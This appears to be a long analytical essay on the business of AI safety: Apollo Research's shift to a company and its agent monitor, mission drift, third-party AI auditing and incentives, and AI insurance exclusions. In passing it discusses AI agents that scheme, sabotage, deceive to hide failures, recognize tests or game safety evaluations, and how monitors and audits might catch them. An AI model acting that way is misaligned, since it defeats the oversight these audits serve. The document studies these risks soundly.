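Founders can work backwards from the failure they expect. To stop a scheming agent, a company would need a record of the agent's actions, a way to judge them, a way to block them and people who respond to alerts. A business worried about leaked passwords needs all four today. Sales to such businesses can pay for most of the system, but probably not for research on judging an agent that tries to look harmless. The founder therefore knows from the start that this research will probably need another source of money.

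The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y), which invested in Apollo, has published *Fifty Years Requests for Startups*, a list of safety companies it would like to back. The likely payers below follow from the list's descriptions, and the last column is a judgment.

| Proposed company | Likely payers | What might carry over to later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of teams of AI agents | Businesses that run many agents | Much of the system for recording and blocking actions |
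| Interpretability as a service | Banks, hospitals, utilities and defence | Methods, if later models are built similarly |
| Very secure data centres | AI developers | Almost everything |
| Controlled access to unreleased models | AI developers, sharing the cost | Most of it, and it would help outside testers |
| Tests of how chatbots affect mental health | AI developers and online platforms | Mainly the software for running tests |

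The last product could do a lot of good, but it would do little to prepare for sabotage by AI. A founder who wants the work to carry over to that problem should probably choose one of the others.

In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson describes what it is like to sell such products. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, and took it through Y Combinator (YC), a programme for start-ups. YC tells founders to make something people want, but that is hard to find out when the problem doesn't exist yet. Petersson's answer is to stay flexible and do things that don't scale, such as working closely with one customer. Andon's first idea failed. Three weeks after changing direction, it had revenue, which made it easy to raise money even though it still had no definite product. It had found a good customer, largely through introductions from people in AI safety.

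YC also teaches that 100 devoted users are better than a million lukewarm ones. Petersson points out that this assumes the company can later find many more users like the first 100, but few researchers and officials buy safety work. He recommends charging more, because buyers with few alternatives will negotiate before they leave. This is less convincing for frontier developers, whose own staff could often do the work. High prices also make a company more dependent on each customer. If it earns $3 million a year from three developers paying equal amounts, it loses a third of its income when one leaves, far more than if the same income came from 1,000 businesses.

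Seldon Labs, which invests in AI security start-ups and trains their founders, reported that Andon and others in its first group had together already won contracts with developers such as xAI and Anthropic and raised over $10 million. Seldon published this while seeking money for its second group and did not give the value of the contracts.

### Apollo Research's change into a company

Apollo Research began in May 2023. On its first anniversary, it described its work as evaluating AI systems for deception, with some interpretability and policy research (Apollo Research, 2024). By December it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its survival was not secure. Its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising, and it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit recurring seven-figure sums (Apollo Research, 2024).

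On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it would leave its host charity and become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) gave two main reasons: demand for its research was growing faster than a non-profit could meet it, and safety work needed to happen on a much larger scale. 50Y led the seed round, the company's first sale of shares to outside investors. Apollo named ten investors but did not disclose how much it raised. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropists would continue to fund its policy work and some of its research.

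Apollo also reserved some board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. They hold one of the three current seats and will hold two if the board grows to six. Either way, they have a third of the votes, so they can object to a profitable but harmful plan, but they can't defeat it alone. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

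A company's legal form probably matters less than who holds the votes. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay argued that an ordinary company can also give up profit for a cause, as Ben & Jerry's did, and that investors slightly prefer ordinary companies. The founder of another safety start-up, Fulcrum Research, replied that when it raised its seed round, no investor cared that it was a public benefit corporation.

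Apollo Research's first product was a monitor for coding agents. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) set out a path from monitoring single agents to monitoring teams of agents, which may disagree or sabotage one another, and then whole companies of agents. If such a company accidentally rewarded its agents for hiding failures, they would learn to deceive. The plan follows Hobbhahn's transfer argument, since Apollo would earn money at each stage while preparing for the next.

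In January, Apollo had only an early working version of its product. In February, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced it as Watcher and announced a partnership with the networking company Tailscale, whose software collects agents' logs for Watcher to analyse. Watcher looked for more than twenty kinds of failure, from dangerous code to deception. Later in the year, Apollo made it free to install. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* promotes it mainly as protection against leaked credentials and ruined projects, and invites teams to contact Apollo about running it on their own systems.

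By November, Apollo Research's home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, was advertising that Watcher monitored trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a month for fast-growing companies and multinationals. Apollo has not named these users or published Watcher's revenue. There is good evidence that people use Watcher, but not that they would pay for it. Monitoring two trillion tokens a month would earn Apollo $200,000 at a hypothetical fee of 10 cents per million tokens, but nothing if the users had free access.

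Frontier developers gave Apollo other work, which was to assess the monitoring systems they had built for their own coding agents. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists two of these pilots, one with Anthropic, published in July 2026, and one with OpenAI in September. The pilots gave Apollo two prominent clients, but those clients' monitoring systems could compete with Apollo's Watcher. Watcher runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and many customers may be satisfied with the protection that comes with the agent.

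In October Apollo announced that it was moving away from such assessments and towards "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI had given Apollo three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo reported on in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's account of the terms, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unflattering.

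Within three weeks the two companies were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation and said discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

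The change of emphasis brings Apollo closer to the danger it was founded to study. But only a handful of companies can buy embedded evaluations, and the dispute shows how much one of them can affect the work. Income from Watcher would make it easier for Apollo to walk away from a bad agreement. So far Apollo has shown that a safety company can raise money and attract users within a year, but it is not yet clear whether its bet on later systems is right.

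### The pull of more profitable work

Customers who buy safety tests often want other things too. Hobbhahn expects AI developers to ask for tests of what their models can do and for simulated tasks to train them on, both of which he expects to be more profitable than safety tests. Suppose ten engineers could earn $2 million a year from safety tests or $6 million from training tasks. Each engineer who switches brings in another $400,000 a year, and no single switch looks like abandoning the mission. A monitoring company might also find that customers will pay more to learn how productive their agents are than how safe they are.

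Hobbhahn replies that founders who care about the mission will resist, and will do more good than founders who only want profit. That may be true, but good intentions are hard to verify. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains firmer commitments. Apollo refuses pay that depends on what it finds, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules protect the honesty of its evaluations, but they wouldn't stop it from selling something else.

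Even a product that stays the same can speed up AI development. The reader who was considering building monitors worried that they would make AI more profitable and so attract more investment. Someone involved in Apollo's decision replied, arguing that monitors were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, on which hundreds of people already work full-time. This argument addresses the technical effect of monitors better than their effect on investment. A single start-up probably has a tiny effect on total AI investment, but monitoring could have a considerable one if it became as widespread as Hobbhahn hopes.

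Founders are also bad judges of their own compromises. Hobbhahn warns that they may justify selling capability work because it helps the company grow and so increases its safety budget, or justify building monitors for ordinary faults because the company learns to build better monitors for dangerous ones. Both arguments can be true, which makes them tempting. One remedy is to postpone deciding whether to form a company. Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration, then convert the money into shares if the research suits a company, or into a donation if it doesn't. This reduces the pressure to find a business where none exists, though the founder may still prefer the option with the larger salary.

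Successful start-ups often change products at least once, but a safety company has few related products to switch to, because many safety problems have no commercial version. A founder whose customers won't pay for safety may have to choose between selling something that speeds up AI and laying off staff. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, by a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, reports that outside cybersecurity and evaluations it isn't easy to find an important safety problem with a large market. Coordinal was moving towards non-profit status at the time.

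Another reader of Hobbhahn's essay thought founders should worry less about this and first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. Andon's quick change of direction somewhat supports flexibility, and the market for securing business agents has since given founders more options. But the plan depends on the company returning to safety, and by then it will have investors who backed the profitable product and staff who joined to build it. If the chance of returning is only one in four, the company would have to do more than four times as much good after returning as it would have done by staying with safety, even if the profitable product did no harm.

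### Fixing the failures that would have raised the alarm

Even a company that stays on course may only replace safety work that developers would have done themselves. Suppose AI agents cause 100 public incidents a year, and developers would respond to complaints by improving their products until there were 40. A start-up's tool reduces the number to 70. The developers now have less to fix, so they spend less. The total still ends up at 40, so the start-up has saved the developers money without making anyone safer.

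The political effect could be worse. If legislators would act only after a year with more than 50 incidents, a tool that kept the number at 45 would prevent some small harms but also keep a law from passing that might have prevented a large one. Fewer visible failures would also give the company's customers less reason to pay.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on warnings leading to useful action, and the attacks before September 11 did little to prepare American insurers. The incidents also harm people whether or not anyone learns from them. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to do irreversible damage, but once they can, the argument no longer holds, because the next failure may be a catastrophe instead of a warning.

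A safety company can also prevent harm and still provide evidence of the danger. When a monitor blocks an agent from wiping a database, it creates a record of the attempt, which the company could publish. Apollo has said it intends to release risk reports from large deployments. Customers may object because the records can contain their private code, but they might accept the release of anonymous totals. If 2,000 companies let a vendor report how often it blocked serious sabotage, legislators would have better evidence than they get from occasional scandals.

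The objection is strongest against products that remove a symptom but not its cause. Apollo reports on its home page that visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, and asks whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they predict will earn a good grade. In the second case, customers could cancel their monitoring when they most need it.

### Signs that a company is drifting

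Even investors in safety start-ups expect some drift. Seldon lists it among the most likely ways its own programme could fail, and expects that drift would leave it with competent teams doing less important work. Boards, donors and customers can watch for this.

| Sign of drift | What to ask for | Apollo in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work brings in a growing share of income | Revenue and staff time for each product | Unpublished |
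| New features have no link to later dangers | The later failure that each large project prepares for | Has a published plan, though it promotes Watcher mainly on present dangers |
| Research shrinks as sales grow | Numbers of researchers and publications | Still publishes research on scheming |
| Customers gain influence over findings | Payment terms and the right to publish | Refuses pay tied to results, but OpenAI can request redactions |
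| The company stops criticising its customers | Examples of public disagreement | Criticised OpenAI in December |
| Mission directors lose influence | Board seats and votes | One seat of three at the start |

It is a warning sign if nobody at a safety company can explain how its product would help with a more capable AI system, or if the explanation changes whenever a large customer asks for something new. Selling to ordinary businesses is not a warning sign, because those sales may keep the company alive. Founders can make drift from the safety goal easier to detect by writing down limits before they are tempted to exceed them. For example, they could promise that no more than a fifth of the engineers will do capability work, and let an independent director announce any breach.

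Turning down money is better evidence of a company's motives than a mission statement, though it can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Goodfire might have meant more valuable to the public or to its shareholders.

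## Making the quality of safety work visible to buyers

A founder who stays focused on safety can still lose to a competitor who does worse work if customers can't tell the difference. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. It applies just as well to AI testing.

Suppose three kinds of firm test AI agents, in equal numbers. (All figures are invented.)

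| Kind of firm | Cost of a test | Value of the test to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Ordinary | $50,000 | $66,000 |
| Shallow | $5,000 | $12,000 |

If buyers could tell the firms apart, they would pay each firm more than its costs. When they can't, they will pay at most the average value of a test, $66,000. At that price thorough firms lose $14,000 a test, so they leave. The average value of the remaining tests is then $39,000, which is less than ordinary firms' costs, so they leave too. Only shallow tests remain, selling for $12,000 or less. One sale by each kind of firm would have created a total of $63,000 of value beyond costs, but the shallow firm's sale creates only $7,000 of that.

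Markets seldom collapse this completely, because buyers ask for references and return to sellers who served them well. But reputations form slowly when the events that test a product are rare. Until an agent attempts sabotage, a monitor that would miss it looks as good as one that would catch it.

A certificate can bring thorough firms back into the market if enough shallow firms fail to get it. In an example without ordinary firms, every thorough firm passes and the certificate costs $15,000, which raises the cost of a thorough test to $95,000. A buyer who trusts the certificate will pay that much. But if half the shallow firms also pass, the average certified test is worth only $84,000, and the thorough firms leave again. With these numbers, the certificate works only if about 70 per cent of shallow firms fail.

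### From measurements to a profession

There are five common remedies, and each works better when the earlier ones are in place. The first is agreed measurement, so that two testers of the same system get roughly the same answer. This is feasible for leaked records or biased hiring decisions, but much harder for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

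Standards turn measurements into requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 24027 covers ways of measuring bias, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to apply widely, but a company that manages its AI work well can still build a dangerous product.

Certificates show buyers that a particular product met a standard. One such standard is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created for AI agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking the certificate, and testers attack its agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up or takes actions it shouldn't. AIUC revises the standard every quarter to keep up with new kinds of attack. UiPath, which sells software for automating office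 work, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, were among the first companies to obtain the certificate.

AIUC also sells insurance to certified companies. Like Hartford with boilers, it loses money if its inspections are poor, so it has a stronger reason to be strict than the accountants who write SOC 2 reports. But it also earns more when more companies qualify, and early in a product's life, new customers probably matter more to it than claims that may be years away.

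AIUC-1 mainly helps business buyers. A company that buys a customer-service agent can ask for the certificate instead of testing the agent itself. But most certified agents run on a model that another company trained, and the agent's seller can't show an auditor how that model was trained. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a seller is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

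The fourth remedy is accreditation, in which an authority checks the auditing firms. The last is to make auditing a profession, whose members need a qualification and can lose it for bad work. Both help buyers who know too little to judge an auditor's methods.

### Why the UK started with people

The UK government considered several of these remedies in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance. It listed four challenges:

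- **Quality.** Buyers find it hard to judge the existing certificates in AI assurance, and none come from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.
- **Skills.** Auditors need some mixture of machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and seldom practical.
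- **Information access.** Customers hold back data and models to protect their secrets. Some don't know what an auditor needs and are afraid of sharing too much.
- **Innovation.** New AI capabilities call for new tests, but assurance firms see little of how developers build their systems, and the market gives them weak reasons to invest.

The roadmap compared three models for improving quality. Government could support certificates for individual professionals, certificates for processes (such as a particular way of doing a bias audit), or accreditation for whole firms. Certificates for AI products were outside the roadmap's scope.

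The roadmap prefers professional certification, mostly because of problems with process certification and accreditation. Few firms have adopted the standards that a process certificate would rely on, and certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and would make the method harder to change. The roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Accreditation is difficult because assurance firms sell such varied services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

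Professional certification is attractive while methods are changing because a trained person can switch to a better test without waiting for a committee. Demand for it already exists. BCS, the professional body for IT, has called for registration of people who work in AI assurance, although it presumably has an interest in the proposal because it would like to run the register.

Even so, the government judged in the roadmap that it was too early for a regulated profession. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also help draw up a skills framework and work out what information each type of assurance requires. A certificate or register would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for a field that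 once lacked common ones. The government also set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop ways of checking highly capable systems, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026.

Starting with people does little for buyers if the accepted methods don't work, because a qualification shows only that someone knows those methods. American accountants were an established profession in the 1930s, yet many didn't check that a client's inventory existed. The fund could therefore do more good than the code of ethics if it pays for better measurements, but it is small. An earlier government competition, which spent just over £500,000 on four teams working on bias, shows that small sums can produce usable tools for everyday problems. However, nobody has shown that the fund's £11 million is enough to produce a reliable test for a deceptive model.

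### Four levels of confidence in a frontier developer

The UK roadmap covers the whole market, including products such as recruitment software, while the January 2026 audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers only developers whose general-purpose systems are within a year of the state of the art. Several contributors have a stake in the proposal. Lead author Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and others work for METR, Apollo and AIUC, which could get more work if developers adopted it.

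The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. Its cost estimates are rough, and it describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What could still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
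| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything relevant, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

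Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as a reliable way to prove that a company hasn't trained a large model in secret. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a party that expects cheating, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

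Auditors need to see so much because a true finding about one system can mislead people about the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Even a small change can make a finding out of date, as when an auditor tests an agent that can only read files and the developer then lets it delete them. The proposal therefore wants certificates to lapse automatically after important changes. To protect secrets, it suggests measures such as letting auditors work only on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes must.

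Brundage and colleagues give markets a considerable role in their proposal, because customers, investors and insurers would all find it easier to deal with an audited developer. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, as in the worked example above. But they doubt that markets are enough. Some developers don't sell to businesses, and Safe Superintelligence doesn't yet sell anything, so no customer can demand an audit. Others may see an advantage in skimping on safety while the industry is still years from steady profits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to ask for audits when buying AI, and they discuss wider legal requirements without settling on one. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

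Delay, lost secrets and embarrassing findings probably deter developers from audits more than the price does. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can afford a $1 million audit.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of what an outsider can learn. Brundage and colleagues counted an early review, from 2025, among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report with and without the confidential passages (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

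Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. One of the argument's numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, such as that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but could not check whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers have to consider that a harsh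 review might never have been published.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

METR drew on much more non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A buyer who knew only the headline conclusion would have missed this possibility.

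The public still couldn't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but another equally honest evaluator might have interpreted the evidence differently.

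### When the audited company pays

METR (2026) reports that it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. An unpaid evaluator doesn't need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to get access. Unpaid work is also hard to expand, because someone else has to pay the evaluator's staff.

Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture, which it named in September to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The UK's fund, by comparison, is worth about $15 million. Anthropic also said that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought pooled or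 government money would be better, but neither was available. Accenture has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it is the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent.

A common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often use 10 or 15 per cent as a warning level. If a specialist evaluator earns $5 million a year, a single $1 million audit exceeds either level. Accenture earns about $70 billion, so $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 1 per cent. The rule therefore favours large consultancies over small groups that know more about AI risk. It also doesn't account for Accenture's interest in the products it uses and sells its expertise in.

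Brundage and colleagues want progress on other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, before the industry settles into bad habits. They also want auditors to publish their terms and to receive the same fee whatever they find. A fixed fee helps, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what happens when someone changes who picks and pays the auditor. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

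The experiment covered 473 factories. A random 233 of them got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians went back to some of the factories to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The other 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

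Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a factory had complied.

Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had good reasons not to report it. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This change was modest compared with the change in honesty, but it shows that better reports affected what factories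 did.

The experiment is a strong reason not to assume that an AI audit is honest just because an outside firm signed it. It also suggests a practical arrangement in which developers pay into a common fund, someone other than the developers picks the auditor, and a second team repeats some of the tests.

Three differences weaken the comparison. Technicians in Gujarat could measure a factory's emissions by putting a probe in its chimney. A second AI team can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it can't determine whether the model has a hidden goal if nobody knows how to measure one. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the limits, whereas a developer that volunteers for an audit can withdraw if it dislikes the auditor. Finally, random selection works best with many competent auditors, and frontier AI has few.

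Today's AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. METR published an awkward finding about Anthropic's models while depending on the company for access, and Apollo criticised OpenAI in public. Both care about their reputations among people who worry about AI risk. Larger firms that enter the market for the fees may care less about that. The trial also tested all four parts together, so it can't show whether a common fund would achieve much without the repeat visits.

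### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that a government's attempt to encourage honest auditing can easily go wrong if it rewards auditors for every unsafe company they find. The paper models a regulatory market, in which private bodies compete to check companies against a target set by government. Companies can be safe or take risks to win a race, and auditors can pay for good detection or make do with poor detection. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

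Suppose better detection costs an auditor $400,000 a year and the government pays a bounty of $1 million for each unsafe company it catches. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the model.) At first the auditor catches several companies and makes a profit. The companies then learn to behave safely when a good auditor is watching. The bounties stop, so the auditor saves money by going back to poor detection, and the companies start taking risks again.

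Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which means paying auditors all the time and taking the money away when one misses something it should have caught. Suppose an auditor receives $500,000 a year for each of five clients, and would lose the full $2.5 million after a serious miss. If poor detection adds a 20 per cent chance of that loss each year, it costs the auditor an average of $500,000 a year. Paying $400,000 a year for better detection is therefore worthwhile, even when every client is behaving well.

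The result depends on someone discovering what the auditor missed. If poor detection adds only a 10 per cent chance of losing the money, the expected loss is $250,000 and the auditor will accept it. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements revealed bad audits within months. An AI auditor who misses a hidden goal might not be found out for years, or until the damage is too large for a fine to matter. The model also assumes that the government can judge what an auditor should have caught, which is difficult if, as Cotra argues, there are no settled methods for measuring the danger.

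Even so, the model helps identify a weakness in existing contracts. A developer may pay outside testers a bonus for each flaw they find, as software companies do. That works while flaws are plentiful, but it gives testers little reason to keep looking once a system appears safe, and people will trust those systems most. It would be better to pay a steady fee and have a second team repeat tests at random, at least for dangers that the second team can measure.

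Such a scheme needn't cost much. Five audits at AAL-2 would cost about $5 million a year by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $1 million. Persuading developers to accept an auditor they hadn't chosen would be harder than funding the scheme.

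## Insuring AI risk

Insurers, unlike most auditors, lose money when a client's AI system fails. They can respond by setting premiums according to risk, refusing clients who lack certain safeguards, monitoring those they insure, and funding research that lowers claims.

### When a discount makes a safeguard worth buying

Suppose a company that sells customer-service agents has a 2 per cent chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $10 million. (All figures are invented.) It pays $260,000 a year for a policy that covers everything above the first $500,000. Monitoring software would halve the risk and cost $70,000 a year.

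Without insurance, monitoring its agents would save the company an average of $100,000 a year, enough to make the software worth buying. With insurance, the company saves only $5,000 and the insurer gets the other $95,000, so the company has less reason to monitor. The insurer can correct this moral hazard by sharing its gain through a premium discount for monitoring. Any discount between $65,000 and $95,000 leaves both better off, and at $80,000 each gains $15,000 a year.

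So far the discount has only fixed a problem that the insurance created. Insurance helps more when a company is judgment-proof. If this company were worth $2 million, halving the risk would be worth only $20,000 to it without insurance. With the policy and the discount, it would buy the software. But a company worth $2 million has little reason to spend $260,000 a year on insurance, so a customer or a law would have to require it.

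The discount also depends on what the insurer knows. If it believes monitoring cuts the risk by only a quarter, it expects to save $47,500 and won't offer the $65,000 the company needs. Research into which monitors work would help, but a small insurer has little reason to pay for it. If $3 million of research lowered all insurers' AI claims by a total of $20 million, an insurer with a tenth of the market would save $2 million and lose money on the project, while one with a fifth would save $4 million and make money. Fire insurers addressed this problem by funding electrical testing together.

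### The standard exclusions

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard.

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance, which protects a business when others blame it for injuries, property damage or offences such as libel. The three clauses come from ISO, which writes standard wording for insurers and belongs to the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of each. The examples below are illustrations.

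| Clause | Harm from generative AI that it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel | A shop's chatbot gives wiring advice that starts a fire |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work | A machine's AI-written instructions lead to an injury |

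These clauses don't affect every kind of AI loss. An agent that deletes a client's database or gives bad financial advice usually causes a purely financial loss, which falls more under cyber or professional insurance. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through professional policies as well.

*The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to regulators to use AI exclusions, though not all have gone on to use them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force in August. The United States has millions of businesses, so exclusions are still far from the norm. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects wider use soon.

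Insurers have pulled back even though they have received few AI claims. Trout wrote in January that AI-related losses were mounting, but in October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle had reason to play down claims, since he was arguing against broad exclusions and Marsh earns money when clients buy insurance. But a broker of that size should know how many claims its clients are making. Insurers seem to be excluding AI mostly because they don't know what it will cost them.

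### What an exclusion does to demand for safety

The effect of excluding AI losses from a policy depends on the policyholder's customers and assets. If a start-up sells AI agents to hospitals that require proof of insurance, it has to find a specialist insurer, which may ask for a certificate or monitoring before covering it. Those requirements create demand for safety products. A large manufacturer may decide to bear the risk itself, which gives it more reason to be careful than it had when insured. A small firm with few assets, whose customers don't require insurance, will probably do nothing, and anyone it harms may not be compensated.

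An AI exclusion gives a firm no reason to change anything until the firm knows about it, which may not be until its insurer rejects a claim. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported in October that brokers were urging clients to check their cover. A month later, Lucas reported that most had not done so.

The wording of an exclusion also matters. Phillips points out that a broad one could let an insurer reject a claim just because an AI tool played some part, even if human error was the main cause. Such a clause gives users no reason to be careful, since no amount of monitoring will restore their cover. An insurer that restored cover to clients who monitor their agents would directly create demand for monitoring, much as cyber insurers created demand for multi-factor authentication by requiring it. Silent cover, which is how terrorism was insured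 before 2001, doesn't reward care either.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AI exclusions in insurance policies would remove the pressure that turns good practice into industry standards. It also predicts that firms would adopt AI more slowly without insurance. Slower adoption might partly make up for the lost pressure on safety, because firms that use less AI have fewer accidents with it.

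### The specialist sellers

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured AI systems against underperformance since 2018. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL as sellers of policies that cover poor performance, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. Testudo, a start-up, focuses on covering lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI. AIUC insures AI agents and in late 2025 advertised cover of up to $50 million.

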